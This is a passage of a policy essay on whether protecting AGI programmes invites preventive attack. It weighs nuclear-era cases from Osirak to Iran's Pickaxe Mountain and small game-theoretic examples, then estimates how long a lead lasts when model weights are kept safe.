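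Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), pointed out that most large, rapid changes in power come from governments' decisions to build weapons rather than from economic growth. If a rival can see such a decision, its threat to attack deters the builder, and neither the shift nor the war happens. If it can't, the builder may be tempted to work in secret and reveal a finished weapon. The rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion, sometimes against a state that was building nothing. Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified largely by weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

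In Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's model, from *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), a state receives imperfect intelligence about another's progress towards a bomb. It can tolerate the programme while the bomb seems distant, but war becomes a serious possibility once the intelligence suggests the bomb is close.

An AI programme is harder for foreign intelligence services to monitor than a nuclear one, because satellite images of a data centre don't show what its computers are doing. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the first nuclear test, after which everyone knows that the weapon works. A cautious holder may therefore be unable to show that it isn't doing what its rival fears, while a reckless one may expect to do it undetected.

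### Who would attack over AGI?

Burdette and Demelash applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in a 2025 RAND paper, the later version of which is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) quotes the paper's four main variables in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of the possible attacks, their costs, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

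The two-stage condition includes the shift and the cost of war, but it oversimplifies the rival's expectations by assuming that the stronger state will always take as much as it can. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war, partly because few British leaders expected a stronger America to threaten Britain's survival. Burdette and Demelash count a case as inevitable conflict if the rival expects either an armed attack or extortionate demands once the other side is stronger.

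The condition also treats every attack as a decisive war, but a strike on a data centre might only delay the programme. Suppose the rival now gets 0.4 of the benefits each year and expects 0.2 once the holder pulls ahead. With *d* still at 0.9, a strike that stops the programme for good is worth 1.8 to the rival, but one that delays it by two years is worth only 0.34. If the strike could escalate into a war in which the rival lost its whole share for good, the rival could accept a 45 per cent risk of that war to stop the programme, but only about 13 per cent to delay it. The tolerable risks would be much lower if the war were nuclear, because it would destroy far more than the benefits in dispute.

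Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive attack and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack in order to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. In their view, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as Clark notes, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

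The two-stage condition suggests that a monopolist might be more likely to attack than a state that is behind. If a state with AGI would win a war with probability 0.8 today but only 0.5 once its rival also has AGI, and war costs it 0.1 a year, attacking now is worth 7 to it and waiting is worth at most 4.6. A state that is behind has worse odds and probably higher costs. If it would win with probability 0.3 at a cost of 0.25 a year, attacking is worth only 0.5, and the state with AGI can easily offer it more than that. The monopolist also knows what AGI can do, while the state behind would have to rely on a forecast when deciding whether to attack.

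Analysts should therefore run the test for the holder as well as for the rival. Secure control may protect the holder's programme and still leave the holder tempted to attack any state that comes close to matching it. That temptation does not always lead to an attack. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, although some prominent people urged it to. Attacking is much more dangerous if the state that is catching up already has nuclear weapons.

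### Would nuclear weapons still prevent the war?

That last point depends on nuclear deterrence surviving AGI. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI could undo deterrence only by enabling a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he expects neither.

Fearon points to the complexity of a first strike and the defender's decoys. He also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed to find submarines and mobile launchers may be beyond any computer. Some of the defender's choices are unpredictable in principle, because if a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, even the most capable AI has nothing to analyse until the order goes out.

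Even a perfect missile shield would not rule out a nuclear attack, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive on missiles. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into well-policed countries, and Fearon thinks a frightened state might do the same with small nuclear devices. He notes that worries about American missile defence seem to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances by itself.

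Fearon uses North Korea as an example of a state that far richer enemies can't conquer. It has a tiny economy and about 2 per cent of China's population, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion, and the United States has not managed to coerce it into giving them up.

He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake. The holder fears nuclear war too, so it can't force as many concessions from a nuclear-armed rival as its economic lead would suggest. The two-stage condition, in which a rival too frightened to fight ends up with almost nothing, therefore overstates what such a rival loses by waiting and its reason to attack.

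Fearon thinks two nuclear powers could still stumble into war over something both care about intensely, such as Taiwan. But he expects the worst effects of AGI to come from small groups, which it could help make biological or chemical weapons.

Much of the disagreement with Fearon is about how far anyone can reason about a machine smarter than people. He objects to arguments in which AGI can do anything physics allows. If that were true, he says, the only sensible policy would be to destroy AI work everywhere at once, and a race would make no sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. Rendall and colleagues reply that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a reason to doubt Fearon's conclusion, but it doesn't support the opposite one.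 With his argument about submarines and coin tosses, Fearon at least identifies obstacles an attacker would have to overcome.

### What leaders believe

A leader may attack without knowing Fearon's argument. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in the same collection that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. In the two-stage condition, *p*, *p′* and *c* are all a leader's estimates, and there is hardly any evidence to correct a bad estimate of *p′*.

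Nuclear retaliation ruled out war in the earlier calculation because the worst possible peace, in which the rival lost everything in dispute, was worth zero. A leader who expected the holder to destroy the country or overthrow the government would value that peace at less than zero. Let *p* be 0.5 and *c* be 0.6, so that an attack is worth −1. If the rival expects a peace worth −0.25 a year once the holder is stronger, waiting is worth at most −1.25. The rival then does better by attacking, even though it expects to lose more from the war than it gains.

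Burdette and Demelash describe leaders in nearly this position, who believe that AGI will leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction. They add that such leaders would also have to believe they could prevent this by force without starting a general war. A government that thinks any strike on the holder will end in nuclear war has little reason to attack, because attacking would bring about the disaster it wants to avoid. Belief in AI's power is therefore most dangerous when leaders also believe they can keep an attack small or conceal who carried it out.

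Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that leaders will think this way. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. Even if they took it seriously, they might have no reliable way to eliminate a rival's programme. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to go to war over an activity that looks harmless.

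Rendall and colleagues' first reason will hold only as long as politicians remain sceptical. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it became evident that the rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Persuading leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power may make a preventive attack more likely, but keeping quiet will leave leaders unprepared for the change. Advisers could reduce this problem by explaining both what AGI might do and what it probably can't. A leader who expects rapid progress in AI, but also expects his country's submarines to survive it, has much less to fear from waiting.

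## Check whether protection gives the rival a deadline

A rival that is unsure whether the holder's programme is dangerous has a good reason to wait, because it may learn that the programme is harmless. Protection can remove that reason. If the holder is burying its data centres, a rival that waits may find out that the programme is dangerous only when it can no longer stop it. The rival then has to decide whether to act before construction is finished, while it is still unsure.

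A deadline like this can make an attack more or less likely, depending on how suspicious the rival already is. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the rival believes the programme has a probability *q* of doing it 100 units of harm and will otherwise do it none. A strike does the rival 30 units of harm, including retaliation and foreign anger, whether or not it works. The strike stops the programme with probability 0.8 if the holder hasn't yet hardened the site, and with probability 0.2 afterwards.

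Without hardening, the rival can wait until it learns whether the programme is dangerous. It attacks only if the programme is dangerous, because it then loses 30 by striking but avoids an average loss of 80. The chance of a strike is therefore *q*. Attacking earlier would work no better, and the rival would lose 30 needlessly if the programme turned out to be harmless.

Now suppose the holder will finish hardening the site before the rival learns the truth. After that, a strike would save the rival only 20 on average, which is less than it costs. If the rival is going to attack at all, it has to attack now, and this pays only if

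0.8 × 100 × *q* > 30, which simplifies to *q* > 0.375.

If *q* is 0.3, protection cuts the chance of a strike from 30 per cent to zero. If *q* is 0.5, protection raises the chance from 50 to 100 per cent, and the strike comes earlier. Half the time, that strike hits a harmless programme that the rival would have left alone if it had had time to learn it was harmless.

Protection leaves the rival worse off in both cases. Its expected loss rises from 15 to 30 when *q* is 0.3, and from 25 to 40 when *q* is 0.5. The more trusting rival stays peaceful because it has no good way to attack, but it still faces the danger.

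If a strike costs the rival 90, it never attacks, because striking even an exposed site saves it only 80. Fearon would probably say that a nuclear-armed holder fits this case. Such a holder might still want protection against theft, but it would not need hardened buildings to prevent a war.

### Changing the assumptions

The 0.375 threshold is the losses a state would incur by striking, divided by the losses that striking an exposed site would prevent if the threat were real. Other assumptions about losses and timing give quite different results.

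| Assumption | Chance of a strike if *q* = 0.3 | Chance of a strike if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 30% | 50% |
| Hardening finished before the rival learns the truth | 0% | 100%, at once |
| The same, but a strike costs 90 | 0% | 0% |
| The same, but a strike costs 10 | 100%, at once | 100%, at once |
| Protection complete from the start | 0% | 0% |
| Hardening that the rival doesn't suspect, revealed when finished | 0% | 0% |
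| Gradual hardening, with a strike still 60% likely to work when the rival learns the truth | 30% | 50% |

The holder is worst off when a rival loses little by striking. A rival might lose only 10 from covert sabotage, or from an air raid during a war already under way. It would then attack even a hardened site if it knew the threat was real, but it would much rather attack an exposed one. It strikes at once if *q* is above about 0.14. Below that, it waits, and the chance of a strike is *q*, just as it would be without hardening. In this case protection never reduces the chance of a strike, though it does make a strike less likely to work.

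If protection is complete before the programme begins, the rival never has a good moment to attack. A holder should therefore build its defences while other states still think the programme unimportant. If *q* is 0.1 during construction, the rival lets the builders finish, and a later rise in *q* makes no difference. But construction can itself raise *q*. A rival whose *q* is 0.3 might see a government burying its data centres, raise its estimate to 0.4 and attack at once.

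The holder could also harden the site in secret. A rival that suspects nothing will wait, and will find out too late that it can no longer do much damage. The holder then has to reveal the protection, or the rival may attack a site that it wrongly believes is exposed. Secrecy also harms holders that are hiding nothing. Suppose the rival sees a probability *r* that hidden hardening is under way, and expects to discover it when it learns the truth about the programme. The rival strikes at once if

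*q* > 30/(30 + 50*r*).

With *q* at 0.5, the rival strikes if *r* is above 0.6, even if the holder has not hardened anything. Debs and Monteiro described the same problem in secret weapons programmes.

Gradual hardening gives the rival less reason to hurry. If a strike would still have a 60 per cent chance of working when the rival learned whether the threat was real, the rival would attack at once only if *q* was above 0.6. If that chance had fallen to 40 per cent by then, the rival would attack at once if *q* was above about 0.43. But gradual hardening leaves the holder exposed for longer, and a rival that learns the threat is real will still attack.

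If both states have programmes and harden them, each gives the other a deadline. Suppose the truth about one programme reveals nothing about the other. Hardening then cuts the chance of at least one strike from 51 per cent to zero if each state puts *q* at 0.3, but raises it from 75 to 100 per cent if each puts *q* at 0.5.

Protection on both sides may also change the other numbers. A state whose own forces are safe has less to fear from retaliation. If that cut the cost of a strike from 30 to 24, the threshold would fall to 0.3. A state with a safe programme of its own may also lose less if the other succeeds. If that cut the loss from 100 to 60, the threshold would rise to 0.625. The most worrying case is probably one state finishing its protection well before the other, because it could then attack at little risk while its rival was still exposed.

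The example leaves out bargaining and assumes the truth comes out on a known date. Even so, an analyst can use it to identify two dates to look for: when the protection will start to defeat a strike, and when the rival will know what the programme is for. The deadline matters only if the first date comes before the second.

### America's shrinking nuclear lead, 1945–54

Nuclear history is the closest thing to a test. In several cases, a government considered attacking another state's nuclear programme while it still could. Fortified or underground sites can create such a deadline, but so can a growing arsenal or a reactor that is about to start up.

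Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), found that talk of preventive war was surprisingly common among American officials and officers from 1945 to 1954, when they could all see that the American nuclear lead would shrink. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. The Soviet Union had tested its first device ten months earlier and could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships.

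Later that summer the commandant of the Air War College told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week if ordered to, and the Air Force suspended him.

Washington did not attack before the window closed, because a strike risked heavy losses and looked unlikely to settle anything. In May 1949 a military committee reported that even an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of Western Europe in reply. NSC 68, a major review of American strategy in 1950, argued against preventive war partly on these grounds, and by the end of 1954 the government had formally rejected it. The cost of a strike was much closer to 90 than to 30.

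Trachtenberg argues that the shifting balance still influenced smaller decisions. American leaders were cautious while they rearmed, and by 1953 they were more willing to risk escalating the Korean War. The case gives the deadline account some support. The closing window did make officials think about war, but the harm a war would do kept them from starting one.

### China's bomb, 1963–64

American officials came closer to attacking China's programme. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, analysts at an archive of declassified documents, trace the planning in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). They quote an official who heard President Kennedy wonder aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could take out the Chinese facilities. Kennedy hoped to involve the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought Soviet cooperation could decide whether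 China escalated or quickly gave in, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack, which needed many flights.

American analysts thought China was building a plutonium reactor at Baotou. The planners had a deadline because the reactor would be off limits to attack once it was running. In autumn 1963 the United States arranged for Taiwan to fly a spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou to see whether the reactor was hot, but the attempt failed.

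In the end the deadline mattered less than doubts about whether a strike was worth it. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, and after reading this a White House aide saw less reason to attack. In an April 1964 study of possible attacks, Johnson warned that the United States might not know where every target was, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He expected a strike to delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground and strengthen its air defences.

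On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China test a bomb than to launch an unprovoked attack, and the president agreed that day. Burr and Richelson also think he wanted to avoid a wider war, and perhaps a crisis just before an election. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

The Americans had also misjudged the deadline and the target. In August 1964 the CIA did not expect a test until after the end of the year, because it assumed that the bomb would use plutonium and that China didn't yet have enough. China instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had thought it might never be able to complete. The plant had produced its first satisfactory weapons material in January. An attack on Baotou alone would have left it intact.

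The Soviet test of 1949 had also come months, perhaps years, before most Americans expected it. A rival acts on its own estimate of the deadline, which may be wrong. A mistaken estimate can favour peace, as it may have done in 1964, when the window was closing faster than American planners knew. But a frightened government that has been surprised before could set its deadline too early.

### Osirak and the programme that followed

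Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981 fits the deadline account best. France had supplied the reactor, it was under international inspection, and Iraq had not yet started it. The Israeli government said it had to act before the reactor began running, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and another Holocaust would have followed. As in the example, he thought the possible loss was enormous and the harm from waiting was about to rise, so he did not need to be sure of the threat.

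It is much less clear whether the reactor was so dangerous. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that it was poorly equipped to make plutonium for bombs. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and the new programme was badly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

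Some of the delay came from France, which refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count this as one of the indirect ways a strike can work. But Iraq had also learned to hide parts of its programme. When the United States and its allies bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War, they missed some because they did not know about them. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Robert Johnson had feared much the same about China.

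Israel did something similar in Syria in September 2007, when it bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that was not yet running. In both cases Israel attacked a single vital target before it started up. A holder with many sites, or with a programme that has no obvious starting day, would not give a rival such a clear moment to attack.

### Iran's buried sites

Iran spread its nuclear programme over several sites and put one of them, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. The site became public in 2009. In 2011 and 2012 Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was about to enter a "zone of immunity", in which it would have too much equipment underground for an Israeli attack to stop the programme. He wanted Israel to decide before then. American officials thought there was more time because the United States had bombs that could reach deeper. Attackers with different weapons can therefore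 face different deadlines for the same site, and the state with the earlier deadline may not want to rely on its ally to act later.

Israel did not attack Iran in 2012. Fuhrmann and Kreps had called a strike unlikely that January, partly because Iran's programme was so spread out and partly because the two countries had never fought directly. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear work and stopped enrichment at Fordow. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran later resumed enrichment at Fordow.

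In June 2025, more than a decade after Barak's deadline, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Fordow. Iran was by then enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Israel had exchanged direct attacks with Iran in 2024, damaged its air defences and badly weakened its ally Hezbollah. Israel seems to have attacked at least as much because its chances had improved as because they were about to get worse. Building Fordow inside a mountain did not provoke the early strike that Barak's argument implied, nor did it prevent a later one.

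Afterwards President Trump said "obliteration" was an accurate term for the damage. The attackers destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they now know less about what remains. According to the Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), Iran has not let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

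In the example, a rival that waits eventually learns the truth. In Iran's case, the strikes cut off one of the main ways of learning it, so the next decision must be based on weaker evidence.

### Pickaxe Mountain

That decision concerns Pickaxe Mountain, a site near the Natanz enrichment complex. Iran announced an underground workshop there in 2020, after suspected Israeli sabotage wrecked one above ground at Natanz. The underground site may be deeper than Fordow. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found more road activity there in 2026 than in any earlier year. Construction continued at a high rate even after a memorandum of 17 June, in which Iran promised the United States that it would keep its nuclear programme as it was.

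This looks like a clear case of protection giving a rival a deadline. The Gulf News article *Verification gaps and hardened sites complicate US response to Iran's nuclear moves* reports that the Pentagon worries Iran could use hardened sites to restart nuclear work beyond the reach of conventional bombs. The United States and Israel have also been at war with Iran since 28 February 2026, so another raid would add little to the losses and risks they already face.

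The United States has nevertheless not struck the site. In July, the president said American forces would be hitting the area "probably pretty soon" (Gambrell, 2026, *Trump threatens to bomb Iran's deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site*). On 26 November, he said it would certainly be a target if strikes resumed, but added that the United States had seen no "real activity" there (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*). Qatar and Pakistan were still passing proposals between the United States and Iran.

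Two explanations seem plausible. One is that the site doesn't yet hold anything worth a difficult raid. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved uranium-enriching centrifuges into the mountain, but it took the continuing construction as a sign that the site was not yet ready for enrichment. The other is that the chance to destroy the site has already passed. CSIS doubts that even the heaviest conventional bombs would destroy it. If Iran dug the tunnels before it had anything valuable to put in them, the site is close to the case in which protection is complete from the start.

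Pickaxe Mountain has survived so far, but it has not kept Iran out of war. Gambrell notes that Israel and the United States both said they were fighting to stop Iran from ever building a nuclear weapon, and that the war began with the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A rival that can't destroy a protected site may attack the government that owns it.

### Counting strikes since 1941

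After the 2007 raid on Syria, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began listing every case they could find since 1941 in which a state had attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), an early version of an article they published in 2010, they analysed the cases up to 2000 statistically to see what made states more likely to attack or seriously consider it.

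They found three main factors that made states more likely to attack or consider attacking: past violent conflict with the other state, a highly authoritarian government in that state, and widely different foreign policy interests. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845 on the scale of their statistical model, nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be a product of chance. Another team reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figure, according to *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of attempts to repeat published research. The rerun confirms the arithmetic but can't make up for the small number of attacks in the data.

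Most of the attacks on nuclear programs came during wars. Allied forces repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps could name only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. By their account, war matters because past fighting makes a state fear how its enemy would use the bomb. The wartime attacks suggest another reason: a state has less to lose from a raid once it is already at war.

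The link with past conflict also helps explain why Fuhrmann and Kreps's forecast about Iran held for thirteen years and then failed. One of their main reasons for doubting an attack was that Israel and Iran had not fought each other directly, but the two countries did so in 2024.

They also found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation kept states from attacking, which is harder to reconcile with the example, where a high enough cost rules out a strike. Some historical cases fit the example better. Fuhrmann writes in a later chapter, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, that India abandoned a raid on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because its officials feared condemnation, and that military costs helped to stop the United States from bombing China and North Korea.

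The statistics and the histories may both be right. The states with the most to lose from retaliation often face the most dangerous enemies, which are also the enemies they most want to disarm. A statistical model with few cases could therefore easily miss the deterrent effect of expected retaliation. A missing effect also wouldn't show that leaders ignore nuclear retaliation, since few of the targets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

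### The cases nobody can count

Fuhrmann and Kreps did not set out to test whether hardening provokes attacks, and a simple comparison of hardened and exposed sites would not answer the question, because governments that expect an attack are the most likely to bury their sites. Iran, for example, began building its Pickaxe Mountain site because of sabotage at Natanz. Buried sites would therefore tend to belong to states with violent enemies, and someone making the comparison might wrongly blame the digging for the attacks.

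Any list of attacks and planned attacks probably leaves out the best evidence that protection works, which is programmes so well protected that nobody plans to attack them. It also leaves out states that gave up a weapons programme, or never started one, because they feared a strike.

Other gaps in the record hide evidence against protection. Governments keep their attack plans secret, sometimes for decades. The interview in which an official recalled Kennedy's remark about an anonymous airplane dates from 1964 and stayed classified until 1994. In 1988 McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, described the discussions about China as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but Burr and Richelson later found the plans. Historians know about them because American archives eventually opened. Many other governments' archives have not, so there may have been other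 moments when a deadline nearly led to an attack.

Sabotage is harder still to count, because the attacker usually denies it and the victim may mistake it for an accident. This gap in the record matters most for AI, where an attacker could spoil a training run without damaging a building. The attacker could lose little by doing so, and in the example, protection makes strikes of that kind happen sooner but no less often.

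## Estimate how long a protected lead would last

A rival that lets its deadline pass may catch up later, because guarding the weights does not keep a capability in one country forever. How soon the rival expects to catch up affects whether it attacks. In the earlier bargaining example, its chance of winning a war fell permanently from 0.50 to 0.30, and no offer could prevent an attack. If the rival instead expects to regain its old strength after one year, the holder can prevent the attack by conceding 76 per cent of the benefits beforehand, even if the rival gets nothing during that year. If the lead lasts two years and the rival gets nothing in that time, waiting is worth at most about 3.9 to the rival and attacking is worth 4, so no offer is enough.

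### How a capability spreads when its weights are safe

A company has an easier job when it knows that another company has already succeeded. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, describes labs devoting effort to a breakthrough once a competitor has made it. A small team of academics, working from limited public information, came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Several labs also followed OpenAI's o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, with similar models. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), which compares the dates when models first reach the same test scores, puts DeepSeek's R1 about 4.3 months behind the preview version of o1.

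Rivals can pick up useful hints from people and papers. Epoch mentions gossip and researchers who move to labs with less compute, and the ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds blog posts about promising techniques. A rival also needs people who can act on these hints, and China has them. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most of the world's leading AI researchers were undergraduates in China, and a growing number now stay there for their careers.

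Training also gets cheaper. It cost over $1,000 in 2017 to train a program to sort images with 93 per cent accuracy, and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Better chips and algorithms let more developers reach a given level, which the paper calls the access effect. The same improvements let the biggest spenders reach a higher level, so the leader can stay ahead while its old capabilities spread. Its advantage shrinks if further gains are of little use beyond some level of performance, as may be true of some military tasks. For example, a model that can already break into a power company's network doesn't have to be the best in the world to be useful to an attacker.

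A rival can also distil the holder's model by training its own model on the holder's answers. American companies now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and an imitator can avoid using much of that compute. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

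Researchers disagree about how much distillation shortens the lead. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give them a lead of about 13 months, and IFP thinks distillation cuts it in half. The estimate is based on little evidence, including DeepSeek's own experiments. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a leading model's outputs give a new model a good start on reasoning, but strongly disagrees that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without them.

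Finally, a developer may give its model away. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and posted its weights for anyone to download, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Most leading Chinese companies do this with their best models. Even if the holder of a lead never publishes its model, every other country can have the capability once a follower catches up and publishes its own.

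### How far behind are the followers now?

Epoch combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago the leading American model's score was last no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. It uses the same scoring method to compare closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

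Government evaluators run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, from software engineering to mathematics. It kept two of the benchmarks private so developers couldn't have trained on them. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only cyber skills, using 70 short tasks and simulated networks that a model had to attack step by step. It matched each open model with closed models that did about as well and compared their release dates. Epoch AI has a separate cyber index and includes the results in *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

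| Comparison | Gap | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese models, overall | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Leading American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | May 2026 | CAISI |
| Closed and open models, overall | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Closed and open models, cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | July 2026 | UK AISI |
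| Closed and open models, cyber | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

Part of the variation comes from the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model's cyber capabilities well below those of the best American models. On average, those models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, and Kimi K3 completed 17. In 41 attempts to turn a known software flaw into full control of a program, Kimi K3 never succeeded, while the best models succeeded about 20 times. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is uncertain, however, because the evaluators based it on a single benchmark.

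A small gap in scores can also correspond to a long gap in time. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a difference of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). On a test where most good models score near the maximum, a few points may represent many months of work.

All of these comparisons use release dates, but American companies often keep their strongest models private for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. The comparisons also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, whereas a rival deciding whether to wait needs to know when it will reach the leader's current level. UK AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two American models made in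 April 2026.

The gap may be widening. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that it could grow to nine months, as the United States restricts access to chips and American labs block distillation.

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of model weights up to the end of 2025, so these gaps probably show roughly how long a lead lasts when the weights stay safe but most other ways for rivals to catch up remain open. Protecting the weights better could prevent theft from shortening the lead, but to lengthen it, the holder would also have to close off other ways of catching up.

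### What would six months be worth?

Suppose a rival could match the holder's best model in three months by stealing the weights, or in nine by developing its own model. Perfect security would extend the lead by six months. Security that only cut the chance of a successful theft from 80 to 20 per cent would extend the expected lead from 4.2 months to 7.8. The benefit also depends on the rival's next-best route. If the rival could match the model in five months by distillation, even perfect security against theft would extend the lead by only two months.

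If progress is slow, a six-month lead probably won't decide a war. Epoch AI compares the current four-month lag of open models to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is a noticeable improvement but hardly a new kind of weapon. Armed forces also take time to put new models to use. Mueller assumes that states would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely into their economies and militaries. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, as saying that the military impact of AI depends mainly on "the assimilation process". A rival whose models are six months behind could therefore be ahead militarily if it puts them to use faster.

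If AI makes research three times as fast once it reaches a certain level, and the holder gets there first, a nine-month lead gives the holder 27 months of progress at the old pace before the rival reaches the same level. A three-month lead gives it nine. Security therefore adds 18 months of progress, instead of the six it would add without the speedup. If research becomes ten times as fast, security adds five years.

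Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, part of the American nuclear deterrent, had first deployed. At that speed, a rival six months behind might reasonably worry about its own submarines. Fearon's doubts about finding submarines would still apply, but he could not cite existing sensors as evidence.

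The rival's research may speed up too. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) count American models' help to Chinese developers among the sources of Chinese capability. If the rival could buy the same threefold speed-up from the holder, it would finish nine months of work in three, and the holder's lead would be no longer than if the rival had stolen the weights. A rival with far fewer chips would gain less, because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips.

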